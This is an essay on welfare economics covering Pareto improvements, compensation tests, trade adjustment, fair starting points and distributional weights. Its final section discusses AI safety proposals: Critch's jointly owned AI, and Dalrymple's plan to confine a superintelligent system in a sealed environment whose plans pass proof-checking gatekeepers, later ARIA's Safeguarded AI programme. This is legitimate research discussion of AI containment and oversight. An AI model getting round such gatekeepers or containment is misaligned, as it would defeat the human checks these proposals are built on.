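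This is persuasive for a national park that anyone can visit, but less so for Liscow's city. Suppose the rich neighbourhood pays $900,000 of the cost of its own park and the poor neighbourhood pays the other $100,000. The rich gain $1.1 million and the poor, who never use the park, lose $100,000. Progressive taxes make their loss smaller but do not turn it into a gain. Many policies also involve no public spending. If a regulator permits more pollution where residents have less money to pay to avoid it, progressive taxes do not offset the dirtier air. Choi grants that the point about funding does not apply to legal rules.

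Choi questions the idea of bias in legal rules. A law that makes arsonists pay for what they burn counts as biased towards the rich, because they own more and so get more protection. To make it neutral, courts would have to go easier on poor arsonists or harder on rich ones, which few people would call neutral. Choi adds that if taxes do not adjust to offset bias, there is no reason to stop at neutral policies. A city that wants to help the poor should prefer a policy that favours them to one that treats everybody alike, and should weigh the benefit to them against any loss of efficiency.

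That is a good objection to the label, but it doesn't answer Liscow's practical worry. Choi wants higher taxes on the rich and suggests that the absence of such taxes is a failure of politics or democracy, not of efficiency as a concept. A critic can agree with this and still refuse to apply the test in a country where politics keeps failing in this way.

### What the losers have received

Compensation can be difficult even for a government that wants to pay it. Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, studied a petrol tax meant to reduce carbon emissions. He found that no feasible scheme would leave every household at least as well off, and that plausible schemes would probably leave a large share worse off. Sallee explains that governments cannot target payments precisely when people differ in ways the payments do not track. Suppose two families earn the same income, but the tax costs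 one $100 a year and the other $900. If each gets $500 back, the first gains $400 and the second loses $400. Paying each family according to how much it drives would solve this but remove the incentive to drive less.

Often nobody requires any attempt to compensate the losers. Coplan (2018), in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, observes that supporters of cost-benefit analysis do not make its use conditional on a way to compensate the people harmed when a government decides not to regulate. Those people go on breathing polluted air, while the polluter saves the cost of cleaning it up.

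Trade with China is the best-studied recent case. In *Slicing the Pie* (2023), Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi estimated that China's export growth raised average welfare in the United States, although some groups lost several times the average gain. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2016) put the US jobs lost to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million, including knock-on losses at suppliers and local businesses.

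In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas. Where imports per worker rose by an extra $1,000 over a decade, wage and salary income fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, while government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident. Residents include children and pensioners, but even after adjusting for this, the payments covered less than a fifth of the lost wages.

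Only about 23 cents of that $58 per resident came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress created in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Disability benefits rose by more than thirty times as much. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for retraining and gave people an income while they trained. In its later years, workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could instead claim half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A 55-year-old whose pay fell from $45,000 a year to $30,000 would have lost $30,000 over those two years and got back $10,000.

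Roughly 100,000 workers a year qualified for the programme around 2020, but many never enrolled. Those who did seem to have benefited. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to stricter investigators with those whose applications went to more lenient ones, and found that the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The programme's authority lapsed in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers.

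Recent work also undermines the hope that people who lose out will be compensated over time. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues (2025) followed American workers up to 2019. By then, total employment in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports had more than recovered. But the new jobs were mostly in low-wage services and went largely to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, along with immigrants, women and graduates. The manufacturing workers who had lost out mostly did not recover. An analyst looking only at total employment in an area would have concluded that its losses had evened out.

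Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, argue that the usual case for free trade rests on compensation that the winners could pay, and that textbooks obscure the lasting harm to labour with confident claims of net benefits. *Should Trade's Losers Be Compensated?* counters that workers and firms displaced by imports have borne one of the ordinary burdens of living in a competitive economy, and have lost nothing that belonged to them. On this view, a steelmaker never owned its customers, so the case for free trade does not depend on compensating it when they leave.

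Many people accept this about competition at home, as in Brennan's example of the rival hamburger stand. But it is an argument about what people are entitled to. Anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that free trade, together with taxes and benefits, leaves everyone better off. That claim was the reason for keeping growth and redistribution apart.

### Kanbur's safety net

Kanbur tries to keep growth and redistribution separate without abandoning the losers. Designing separate compensation for every trade deal, privatisation and new technology would take more information than governments have, and the payments would often arrive too late. He proposes a permanent system that keeps anyone from falling below a minimum income, whatever the cause. Officials could then judge each policy by its net gain alone.

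Whether Ben loses from the project depends on the level of the minimum. The project takes Ann and Ben from (90, 10) to (110, 5). If the minimum is 8 units, the system then moves 3 units to Ben, which leaves them at (107, 8). He is safe from destitution but still 2 units worse off than before. If the minimum is 12, the system would already have moved them to (88, 12) before the project, and it would bring them to (103, 12) afterwards. Ben loses nothing, but Ann gets all of the growth unless the minimum rises with the total.

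Kanbur admits that people who lose a good income but stay above the minimum would get nothing from his system. They can often block a reform, so governments would still have to compensate some of them separately. He also insists that the short term matters, since people who lose their jobs to imports will take little comfort in hearing that they will find work in five years. Poor countries may be unable to pay for any of this, and he quotes the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a strong supporter of free trade, on their lack of funds for adjustment programmes. *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (Cernea and Kanbur, 2012), which concerns people displaced by development projects, recommends both specific compensation and general safety nets.

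So the defence needs a political system that redistributes, and does so in response to the losses that efficient policies cause. The United States does redistribute to some extent. By Choi's figures, the top tenth of taxpayers pay 21.5% of their income in federal income tax and the bottom half pay 4%. But the China evidence suggests that it largely fails to redistribute in response to such losses. When the factories closed, taxes and benefits changed a little, mostly through programmes designed for other purposes, and the one programme designed for these losses was small and then lapsed. Other countries may do better, and one with generous automatic benefits could reasonably rely on the defence more.

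The order of decisions may also affect whether the tax is ever passed. Before the project, Ann has a reason to agree to a tax if she needs Ben's support to get the project approved. Afterwards she has her 110 units, no longer needs him, and can spend some of the gain on opposing the tax. Ben would therefore be wise to ask for a single vote on the project and the tax, much as Wicksell proposed for spending and taxes, although this would give up some of the separation that Hicks wanted.

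## The alternatives of a fair starting point or weights for the worse off

Contractarians and economists who leave redistribution to the tax system all begin from (90, 10). Some critics of that starting point still want changes to benefit everyone, but they measure the benefit from a different one. Others drop the baseline and compare outcomes by the welfare people get from them, giving more weight to a unit that goes to Ben than to one that goes to Ann.

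### Who may fence the first field?

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defended very unequal holdings in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but only if people came by them justly. A person may keep what they fairly took from nature, or what someone entitled to it freely gave or sold them. Ann may keep 40 units that Ben paid her for something he wanted, but if she stole them, she must give them back and cannot veto their return.

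Nozick called the second case rectification. It requires an estimate of what would have happened without the injustice, and this estimate gets harder to make as time passes. Suppose Ann's ancestor stole 40 units from Ben's ancestor a century ago, and wealth has since grown by 2% a year. Returning the original sum would cost Ann 40 units, while returning what it could have grown into would cost her about 290. Nozick did not claim to have a full theory of rectification. He suggested that the victims of past injustice are probably among the worst off today, so a society might for a time have to do as much as it can for its worst-off group. In practice, this policy would be close to the one Rawls recommends.

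Every chain of fair transfers must begin with somebody taking something that nobody owned. Suppose Ann and Ben each gather 10 units of fruit a year from an open field. Ann fences the field, farms it so that it yields 40 units, and pays Ben 11 of them to work there, which leaves her with 29. Nozick allowed such a taking if it leaves nobody worse off than if the field had stayed unowned. He adapted this condition from John Locke, who required people to leave "enough and as good" for others. Ben now has 11 units instead of 10, so Nozick's condition allows Ann to take the field.

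The policy writer Matt Bruenig objects in *Pareto Fail* that this argument switches between two tests. As a single transaction, the fence is not a Pareto improvement, because Ben immediately loses access to the field. Private ownership as a system may leave everyone better off than having no rules at all, but so would almost any other system. If Ann and Ben owned the field jointly and took 20 units each, both would also be better off than before. Farming the field adds 20 units a year, and Ann gets 19 of them because she was first. If Ben had fenced it first and hired her, he would have 29 units and she would have 11. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly complained that Nozick compares Ann's ownership only with no ownership and ignores these other possibilities.

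A defender can say she deserves a reward for her initiative. But if Ben would have fenced the field a week later, her initiative created the farm only a week sooner, which hardly justifies owning it for ever.

Bruenig also argues that a new tax on next year's income takes nothing from anyone, because nobody has received that income yet. Ann may reply that she was expecting it. Bruenig answers that people's expectations probably add up to far more than the economy can produce, and that capitalism disappoints them all the time, as when a new company takes its rivals' customers. This is a good reply to anyone who treats expectations as property. It works less well against an analyst who compares Ann's income under the tax with what she would earn if the law stayed the same, which the analyst can at least estimate. But this baseline makes existing law the default, and Ann and Ben disagree about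 whether it should be.

### Gauthier's bargain without stolen gains

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that purely self-interested people would accept moral limits on what they do. His bargainers know who they are and what they own, unlike Rawls's, who choose principles without knowing their place in society. But they may not bargain with anything they gained by making others worse off than those others would have been without any contact with them. Pushing someone into a pond makes them worse off in this sense, but leaving them in a pond they fell into by themselves does not. Gauthier allowed an exception for people who can avoid harm to themselves only by worsening someone else's position.

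Suppose Ann and Ben could produce another 20 units by working together, and they split them equally. They would move from (90, 10) to (100, 20). If Ann had stolen 40 of her 90 units, Gauthier would move the disagreement point back to (50, 50), and they would reach (60, 60). If she had instead found better land, the disagreement point would stay at (90, 10), because his proviso corrects for force but not for luck.

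A self-interested thief like Ann may see no reason to accept this, since she gets 60 units if she agrees to Gauthier's terms and keeps 90 if she refuses. Gauthier's answer resembles his point about slaves, who would walk away if nobody guarded them. Ben has no reason to willingly keep a bargain based on coercion, so Ann has to pay for guards. If they cost more than 30 units, she does better by returning what she took, but if they cost less, Gauthier's argument gives her no reason to return it.

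A more serious objection is that the theory still ties people's moral standing to their power. The proviso cancels what Ann gained by using power in the past, but it binds her only towards people she can gain from cooperating with. Suppose working with Ben would bring her 2 units a year, while driving him off his land would bring her 5. She then has no self-interested reason to cooperate, and nothing else in the theory protects him. Nor does it protect him if she can deceive him by promising to cooperate and then breaking her word. People with severe disabilities may have little to offer in a bargain, and animals may have nothing. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves some of them out.

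### Equal shares as the starting point

In a 1981 article, Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an island that nobody owns. Each gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for the island's resources. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. The survivors end up with different things because they want different things, but wealth from before the shipwreck gives nobody an advantage in the bidding.

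Equal money would also settle the dispute over Ann's workshop, because with 50 units each, Ben would outbid her for the right to a quiet night.

Equality would not last long after the auction. If Ann farms while Ben sunbathes, Dworkin would let her keep what she grows, because the difference comes from their choices. But he would partly compensate people for a disability or a lack of marketable talent. To decide how much, he asked what insurance people would buy against these if they all had the same money and faced the same risk. The government would then collect the premiums as taxes and pay the claims as benefits.

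Suppose Ann and Ben were equally likely to be born with the talent to earn 90 units or 10. Each might pay a premium of 20 for a policy that pays 40 to whoever turns out to be the low earner. If Ann were the high earner, she would end up with 70 and Ben with 30. Dworkin expected people to insure only against fairly low incomes. A policy that guaranteed a high income would cost so much that a talented person might have to take the best-paid job available to afford the premium.

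Rawls also began from equality. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's later view that fair cooperation benefits everyone compared with a suitable benchmark, which he takes to be equality. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose Ann would work harder for higher pay, and she and Ben could move from (50, 50) to either (80, 60) or (100, 55). Both are Pareto improvements on equality, but the difference principle selects (80, 60) because Ben does best there. It rules out (90, 10), where he has 40 less than under equality.

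In "The Pareto Argument for Inequality" (1995), Cohen asked why Rawls should accept (80, 60). The argument starts from equality because nobody deserves to be born talented, then departs from it because paying talented people more can benefit everyone. Cohen pointed out that Ann could do the same work for equal pay, which would give (70, 70). Both would still be better off than at (50, 50), and Ben would be better off than at (80, 60). Only Ann's refusal to work as hard for 70 units rules this out. Cohen saw no reason why her talent should entitle her to more later if it did not at the start. *The difference principle* summarises his view as being that the principle, properly applied, permits no departure from equality. Extra pay for unusually unpleasant work is not really an exception, since it only makes up for the unpleasantness.

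Cohen's 1991 lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, compare the case for incentives to a kidnapper's case for a ransom. Children should be with their parents, the kidnapper says, and this child will not be unless you pay, so you should pay. The reasoning may be sound, but it is shameful coming from the kidnapper, who took the child. In the same way, Ann cannot comfortably tell Ben that he would have less if she earned less, because her own refusal makes this true.

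Defenders of Rawls answer that his principle applies to laws and institutions, not to each person's choice of job. A government that made Ann do a particular job for 70 units would take away an important freedom. Cohen wanted talented people to forgo extra pay willingly, not to be forced to work, and he accepted that a government may sensibly give extra pay to those who demand it. So the two sides could recommend the same tax rates and still disagree about whether the result is just. Cohen's argument also shows that an equal start settles little. Ann no longer has 90 units to fall back on, but her ability to withhold her work still gives her bargaining power over Ben.

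Ann would lose some of her units in a move from (90, 10) to any of these fairer starts, so she would probably refuse. Anyone who proposes such a move therefore needs the kind of standard Munger and Vanberg asked for, one that does not depend on her agreement. Nozick and Gauthier would let her keep all 90 units if she found them honestly, but Dworkin and Rawls would not.

### Adding up welfare instead of money

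Other critics estimate how much welfare each person gets in each outcome, add it up and choose the outcome with the highest total. This approach needs no fair starting point, because it does not matter who held what before the change and nobody has a veto.

Suppose, as in the bicycle example, that a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of what they have. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so we can rank outcomes by multiplying Ann's units by Ben's.

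| Change | Ann | Ben | Product | Total welfare | Passes the compensation test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 900 | 6.80 | |
| Growth | 95 | 12 | 1,140 | 7.04 | Yes |
| Transfer | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 7.78 | No |
| Reform | 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 8.29 | Yes |
| Project | 110 | 5 | 550 | 6.31 | Yes |

The reform and the project both pass the compensation test, but the reform raises total welfare and the project lowers it. If Ben falls to 5 units, Ann would have to go from 90 units to 180 for the project to leave total welfare unchanged. If she pays Ben 8 units, as in the earlier example, she ends with 102 units and he ends with 13. The product is then 1,326, and the project becomes a gain.

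For small changes, an analyst can get nearly the same result with distributional weights, multipliers that make a unit of money count for more when it goes to a poorer person. With logarithmic welfare, the weight is one divided by what the person has, so a unit for Ben counts nine times as much as a unit for Ann.

These weights remove Ann's advantage as a bidder. She would pay 8.56 units for the bicycle and Ben would pay 0.95, but dividing each bid by the bidder's money gives 0.095 for both. The weights also settle the workshop case, where willingness to pay favoured Ann and willingness to accept favoured Ben. Ben's weighted figure is higher on both measures, at 0.86 to Ann's 0.39 for willingness to pay and 6.39 to her 0.65 for willingness to accept.

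But this method can approve very wasteful transfers. If a government takes 30 units from Ann, leaving her with 60, Ben needs only 15, 5 more than he has now, to keep the product at 900. Giving him 6 of Ann's units and wasting the other 24 would therefore count as an improvement. Kaplow and Shavell would object that an ordinary tax could help him at far lower cost. Their objection is strong if a legislature would pass that tax.

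### Weights in government

The United States briefly allowed weights for the worse off in federal cost-benefit analysis. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guide for agencies. A household's weight was the ratio of the median income to its own income, raised to the power 1.4. A benefit of $100 would count as $696 for a household on a quarter of the median income and $38 for one on twice the median. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, thought the new version might overhaul how agencies analyse effects on different groups.

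*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) ordered the budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, and the office did so in February. The first analysis to use weights had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in 2024. A participant in that analysis, who then worked at the Food and Drug Administration, argues for reviving the practice in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).

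Britain still uses weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to judging spending proposals, uses nearly the same formula with a power of 1.3, after adjusting household incomes for the number of people they support. Officials must show the weighted result next to the unweighted one so that ministers can see what difference the weights make. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published research on using weights for transport projects, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*.

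The power reflects how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. A power of 1 corresponds to logarithmic welfare.

| Household income | Weight at power 1.0 | UK weight (1.3) | US weight of 2023 (1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 4.00 | 6.06 | 6.96 |
| Half the median | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the median | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

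In Liscow's example, residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for a park and residents of a poor one would pay $500,000. Suppose their incomes are twice the median and half the median. At a power of 1, both parks are worth $1 million. With the British weights, the rich neighbourhood's park is worth about $810,000 and the poor neighbourhood's about $1.23 million. So a fairly small change in the power can change which neighbourhood gets a park.

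### Do weights need comparisons that nobody can make?

Using weights requires comparing different people's welfare, which economists designed the Pareto criterion and the compensation test to avoid. Critics of the American weights repeated Robbins's objection that such comparisons have no scientific basis.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the power, though it uses 1.0 when comparing people today with people in the future. The estimate of 1.3 comes from surveys that asked people how satisfied they were. Using such answers requires assuming that two people who both score their lives at seven out of ten are about equally satisfied. No survey would prove the high-caste man in Robbins's example wrong if he insisted that his seven is worth ten times anyone else's.

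Defenders can answer that the compensation test does not avoid the problem either. If welfare is logarithmic, an extra unit gives Ben nine times as much welfare as it gives Ann, so an analyst who counts their units equally is counting Ann's welfare nine times as heavily as Ben's. This is a good answer to someone who recommends the project because it raises the total, but not to someone who recommends only Pareto improvements, because that person never has to compare Ann's gains with Ben's losses.

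Official weights also assume that everyone with the same income benefits equally from more money. Suppose Ben has an illness that halves the welfare he gets from a given percentage increase in his holdings. Total welfare is then highest when Ann has about 67 of 100 units and Ben has 33. Sen objected to utilitarianism because it can give a disabled person less because of the disability. Weights based only on income would not penalise Ben in this way, but they would ignore his illness.

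*Why Office of Management and Budget's social welfare function is not society's* makes two more practical criticisms. The first is that weighting property losses could be very inefficient. Suppose a town can build one flood wall, which would save either $1 million of property belonging to families on twice the median income or $200,000 belonging to families on half of it. Under the American weights, these count as $379,000 and $528,000, so the town would protect the less valuable property. The richer families could have paid the poorer ones more than $200,000 for the wall and still been better off.

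The other criticism is that weights can make a richer person's safety count for less. Suppose someone on twice the median income would pay 1.5 times as much as a median earner to reduce a small risk of death. If the richer person's dollars had a weight of 0.38, their safety would count for only 57% as much as the median earner's. The two would count equally only if the amount people would pay for safety rose with income fast enough to cancel the weight, and the critic says the evidence does not support this. Many people who want to give more weight to a poor person's dollars would not want a rich person's life to count for less.

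In *Advice on guidance*, Blomquist, an economist who reviewed the draft circular for the government, wanted the main estimates to use ordinary market values, with effects on particular groups shown as well. The British rule of showing results both with and without weights is probably the best compromise. If a policy passes both ways, as the reform does, nobody needs to agree on the right power. If it passes only without weights, as the project does, ministers can see that they are choosing between a larger total and Ben's welfare.

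### Do people respect a starting share decided by a coin toss?

Philosophers who reject the status quo think that a share gained by luck deserves little or no protection. Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary people agree. In *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, they asked Americans to divide money between two strangers. A coin toss had given one stranger $5 and the other $15. Participants could move any whole number of dollars from one to the other, and gained nothing from their choice.

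Some participants learned that the strangers already knew their starting amounts, and the rest that the strangers would only ever see their final amounts. Moving $5 would make the shares equal. Across all 2,352 participants, those told that the strangers would see only final amounts moved $4.35 on average, or 87% of the way to equality. When the strangers knew the starting amounts, participants moved about $3.60, or 72% of the way, and the share who moved nothing rose from 12% to about 25%.

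For comparison, in a session with 206 people, some were told that the strangers had earned their amounts by answering test questions. They moved $1.81 less than people who thought the amounts had been set by a coin flip, so the effect of merit was more than twice as large as the effect of knowing the starting amount.

Most people did not leave the money alone in both groups, which suggests they did not think a lucky share gave its holder a right to it. Charité and colleagues think participants wanted to spare the richer stranger the disappointment of losing money. A broken promise might be another explanation, so in one session the strangers also heard that their amounts might change. The effect was smaller there and the evidence for it weaker. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but the effect also appeared in a session where each decision had a one in ten chance of being carried out.

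A further experiment described a sales manager whose salary had doubled to $250,000 after a larger company took over his firm. People told that this had happened five years ago chose a tax rate 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than people told that it had happened this year. In a version about a lottery winner, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Charité and colleagues treat these results as only suggestive, since readers may have thought that after five years the manager had earned the raise or taken on a mortgage.

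They also warn against using such feelings to justify inequality, because sparing Ann a disappointment leaves Ben with less. In the 1940s the economist Gunnar Myrdal found white Southerners arguing that Black Americans needed less because they were used to living on little. If people grow attached to what they have, a government that plans to redistribute also has a reason to do it early, before Ann gets used to 90 units.

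### A sharing rule that won votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) examines how people with unequal starting shares want to divide what they produce together. In each round of a game, one of four players received 10 coins. The other three each received the same amount as one another, which was also 10 in some groups and less in others, such as 2. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

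Suppose the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything to a shared fund, which grows from 16 coins to 25.6. A libertarian rule, which pays people in proportion to the coins they put in, gives the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each. A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone 6.4. A liberal egalitarian rule, which pays people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, also gives everyone 6.4 in this case. But the rich player could have kept 10 coins by staying out, and so loses 3.6 by contributing under either egalitarian rule. If the rich player stays out under the liberal egalitarian rule, the others get only 3.2 each. Because nobody can take the rich player's 10 coins, they serve as that player's disagreement point, the amount the player keeps if there is no deal.

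Koster and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. They then had an AI system search by trial and error for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. A new group of 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the other rules, then voted on which to use for a further paid game.

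| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, and so partly made up for unequal starts, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It did not win when the starting shares were most unequal, where it got 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to 50% to tell which rule players preferred.

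Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, criticised the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. The vote is also weak evidence of support for redistributing existing wealth, because every rule divided only what the fund produced, not the players' starting coins. A player who votes for the AI's rule might still object to taking 30 of Ann's 90 units.

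The poorer players also had three of the four votes, yet a rule that favoured them more strongly than the winning rule did was less popular. Koster and colleagues trained another version of the AI with simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and when starting shares were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2% of the 736 people who tried both versions preferred the original. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, note that people may be biased towards equal shares even when contributions differ. In this game, though, equal division lost to the AI's rule by a wider margin than any other rule did.

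## Proposals to limit powerful AI to Pareto improvements

Koster and colleagues had an AI system look for a sharing rule that most players would vote for. Some AI safety researchers want a stricter limit on far more powerful systems, which could reshape whole economies. They think these systems should make only changes that leave nobody worse off, or come as close to this as possible.

The limit appeals to its proponents for two reasons. First, if an AI may act only when everyone gains, its builders do not have to choose whose values win, and no group can use it to impose its values on the rest. Second, people who could obstruct the project have a reason to cooperate. Wicksell and Buchanan made similar arguments about governments, and the same difficulty arises here, because someone has to choose the baseline against which gains are measured.

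### Two nations and one machine

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagined two nations, allies or enemies, deciding whether to build an extremely powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on how much it should serve each of them, each may build its own. They would then race each other and have less time to make their systems safe. Critch therefore wanted to make it easier to bargain over a shared system.

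Critch asked what a jointly owned machine must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal for its owners. He proved that giving each owner's interests a fixed weight, such as a half each, can fail to achieve this when the owners have different beliefs.

Suppose Ann and Ben own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Ann is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Ben is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it looks red and to Ben when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy.

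The robot can settle this bet by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the robot observes. If it observes red, equal weights become 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben. Giving Ann the whole cake then scores 27 and halving it scores 20, so she gets all of it.

Each owner expects to gain, yet one of them is certain to end up with no cake. A machine that makes only Pareto improvements, judged by each person's own expectations, can still ruin somebody who was confident and wrong. Such a loss is less tolerable if nations are betting their influence over the future on their forecasts than if two people are betting a cake.

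Critch's theorem also leaves open how much each owner should get. He pointed out that even a machine serving only one of them is Pareto optimal. To rule this out, the machine's policy has to give each owner at least what they would get by refusing to cooperate, a condition Critch left for later work. He warned that owners might exaggerate how well they would do alone. Suppose the machine would produce 100 units, and without it Ann would get 70 and Ben 10. If they split the gain equally, Ann ends with 80 and Ben with 20. If Ann convinces Ben that she would get 80 alone, she ends with 85 and he gets 15. A nation that would do better alone because it has more computers and engineers would likewise get a larger share, even if every owner reported honestly.

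### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, has made the fullest proposal. In August 2023 he published *A list of core AI safety problems* with his plans for solving them. He wanted to keep a superintelligent system inside a sealed computing environment and release only limited plans that came with a mathematical proof of safety. Some of these plans would be "pivotal processes", courses of action large enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

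Dalrymple ended his list with an ethical standard. He wrote that such plans should be as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", both by each citizen's own standards and from an impersonal view of wellbeing. The two can conflict, since Ben might welcome a plan that made cigarettes free even if it shortened his life. Dalrymple's practical reason for the standard was that engineers and governments need to feel good about the project and work together without hiding their goals.

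The words "as close as possible" make this weaker than the Pareto requirement. They also leave unclear how to measure closeness. Suppose Ann loses 1 unit and Ben gains 30 under one plan, while Ben loses 1 unit and Ann gains 40 under another. Deciding which plan is closer to a Pareto improvement requires comparing Ann's loss with Ben's, which is the comparison that the Pareto criterion was meant to avoid.

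Dalrymple also hoped to define the "boundaries" around people that an AI must respect. In Lakin and davidad (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he said he wanted to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. An AI might predict people so well that it treats them as part of its environment. Boundaries could help it identify them as players it should cooperate with. People would also need a way to consent to having a boundary crossed, as a patient does when a surgeon cuts out a tumour.

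A reader replied that boundaries could also formalise property rights, but that those rights vary with law and custom. A boundary around the body protects Ann and Ben equally, while one around property protects 90 units for Ann and 10 for Ben.

### Nash bargaining and the random dictator

Dalrymple's method for choosing a plan was to accept different models of the world and different specifications from all the stakeholders, and then search for a Nash bargaining solution. The mathematician John Nash proposed this solution in 1950. Write *d*₁ and *d*₂ for Ann's and Ben's utility at the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that give each of them at least this much, the solution is the one with the largest value of

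(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities in the outcome.

Suppose a person's utility is the number of units they have, the disagreement point is (90, 10) and the total can grow to 120. If Ann takes all 20 new units, the product of the two gains is 20 × 0 = 0. If she takes 15, it is 15 × 5 = 75. The product is largest, at 10 × 10 = 100, when they split the new units equally and reach (100, 20).

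Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto optimal, treat people in identical positions alike, not depend on the scale used to measure anyone's utility, and not change when options that nobody chose are removed. None of these concerns whether the disagreement point is fair.

Dalrymple proposed using a random dictator as the baseline for bargaining. A lottery with equal chances would pick one citizen to decide what happens. If Ann and Ben are selfish and the dictator may do anything, whoever is picked would take all 120 units. Each would get 60 on average, so their unequal wealth makes no difference. A bargain that starts from this baseline is arguably fair, but it would leave Ann with 60 units instead of the 90 she has today, so it is not a Pareto improvement on the present.

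In 2024, after a critic objected that a fanatical dictator could order terrible things done to everybody else, Dalrymple clarified that the dictator would only choose among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. Suppose that world is (90, 10). Ann as dictator can take at most the 20 new units, giving (110, 10), and Ben can do the same, giving (90, 30). The average of the two outcomes is now (100, 20), which restores the full starting gap of 80 units.

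| New total | Average with an unrestricted dictator | Average with a restricted dictator |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | (60, 60) | (100, 20) |
| 200 | (100, 100) | (140, 60) |
| 1,000 | (500, 500) | (540, 460) |

With any number of selfish citizens, the restricted lottery gives each person what they would have had anyway plus, on average, an equal share of the growth. At a total of 200, equal shares would be a Pareto improvement on (90, 10), but the lottery still leaves Ann 80 units ahead on average. The gap matters less as the total grows. The engineer Eric Drexler gives a similar reason for expecting abundance to soften conflicts over shares.

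The average is only the disagreement point, and bargaining can improve on it if Ann and Ben dislike risk. Suppose their welfare is logarithmic. Ann then considers an even chance of 110 or 90 as good as 99.5 for certain, and Ben considers an even chance of 10 or 30 as good as 17.3. That leaves 3.2 of the 120 units for a bargain to share, and Nash's formula gives about (101, 19). Ben gets slightly less than he would at (100, 20) because the lottery is riskier relative to what he has, so he will give up more to avoid it.

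The clarification is useful because an unrestricted dictator could take Ben's last 10 units or do much worse. But a limit on the dictator need not protect Ann's lead. If the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on (50, 50), Ann would choose (70, 50), Ben would choose (50, 70), and the average would again be (60, 60). The lottery treats Ann and Ben alike in both versions, so the difference in their final shares comes entirely from the baseline.

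### What became of the programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded Dalrymple to develop his approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. The programme's first aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check those guarantees.

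The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities it needed. ARIA cancelled that part of the competition shortly before applications closed.

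Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser. Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis from May 2026, that £18 million meant for training models went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

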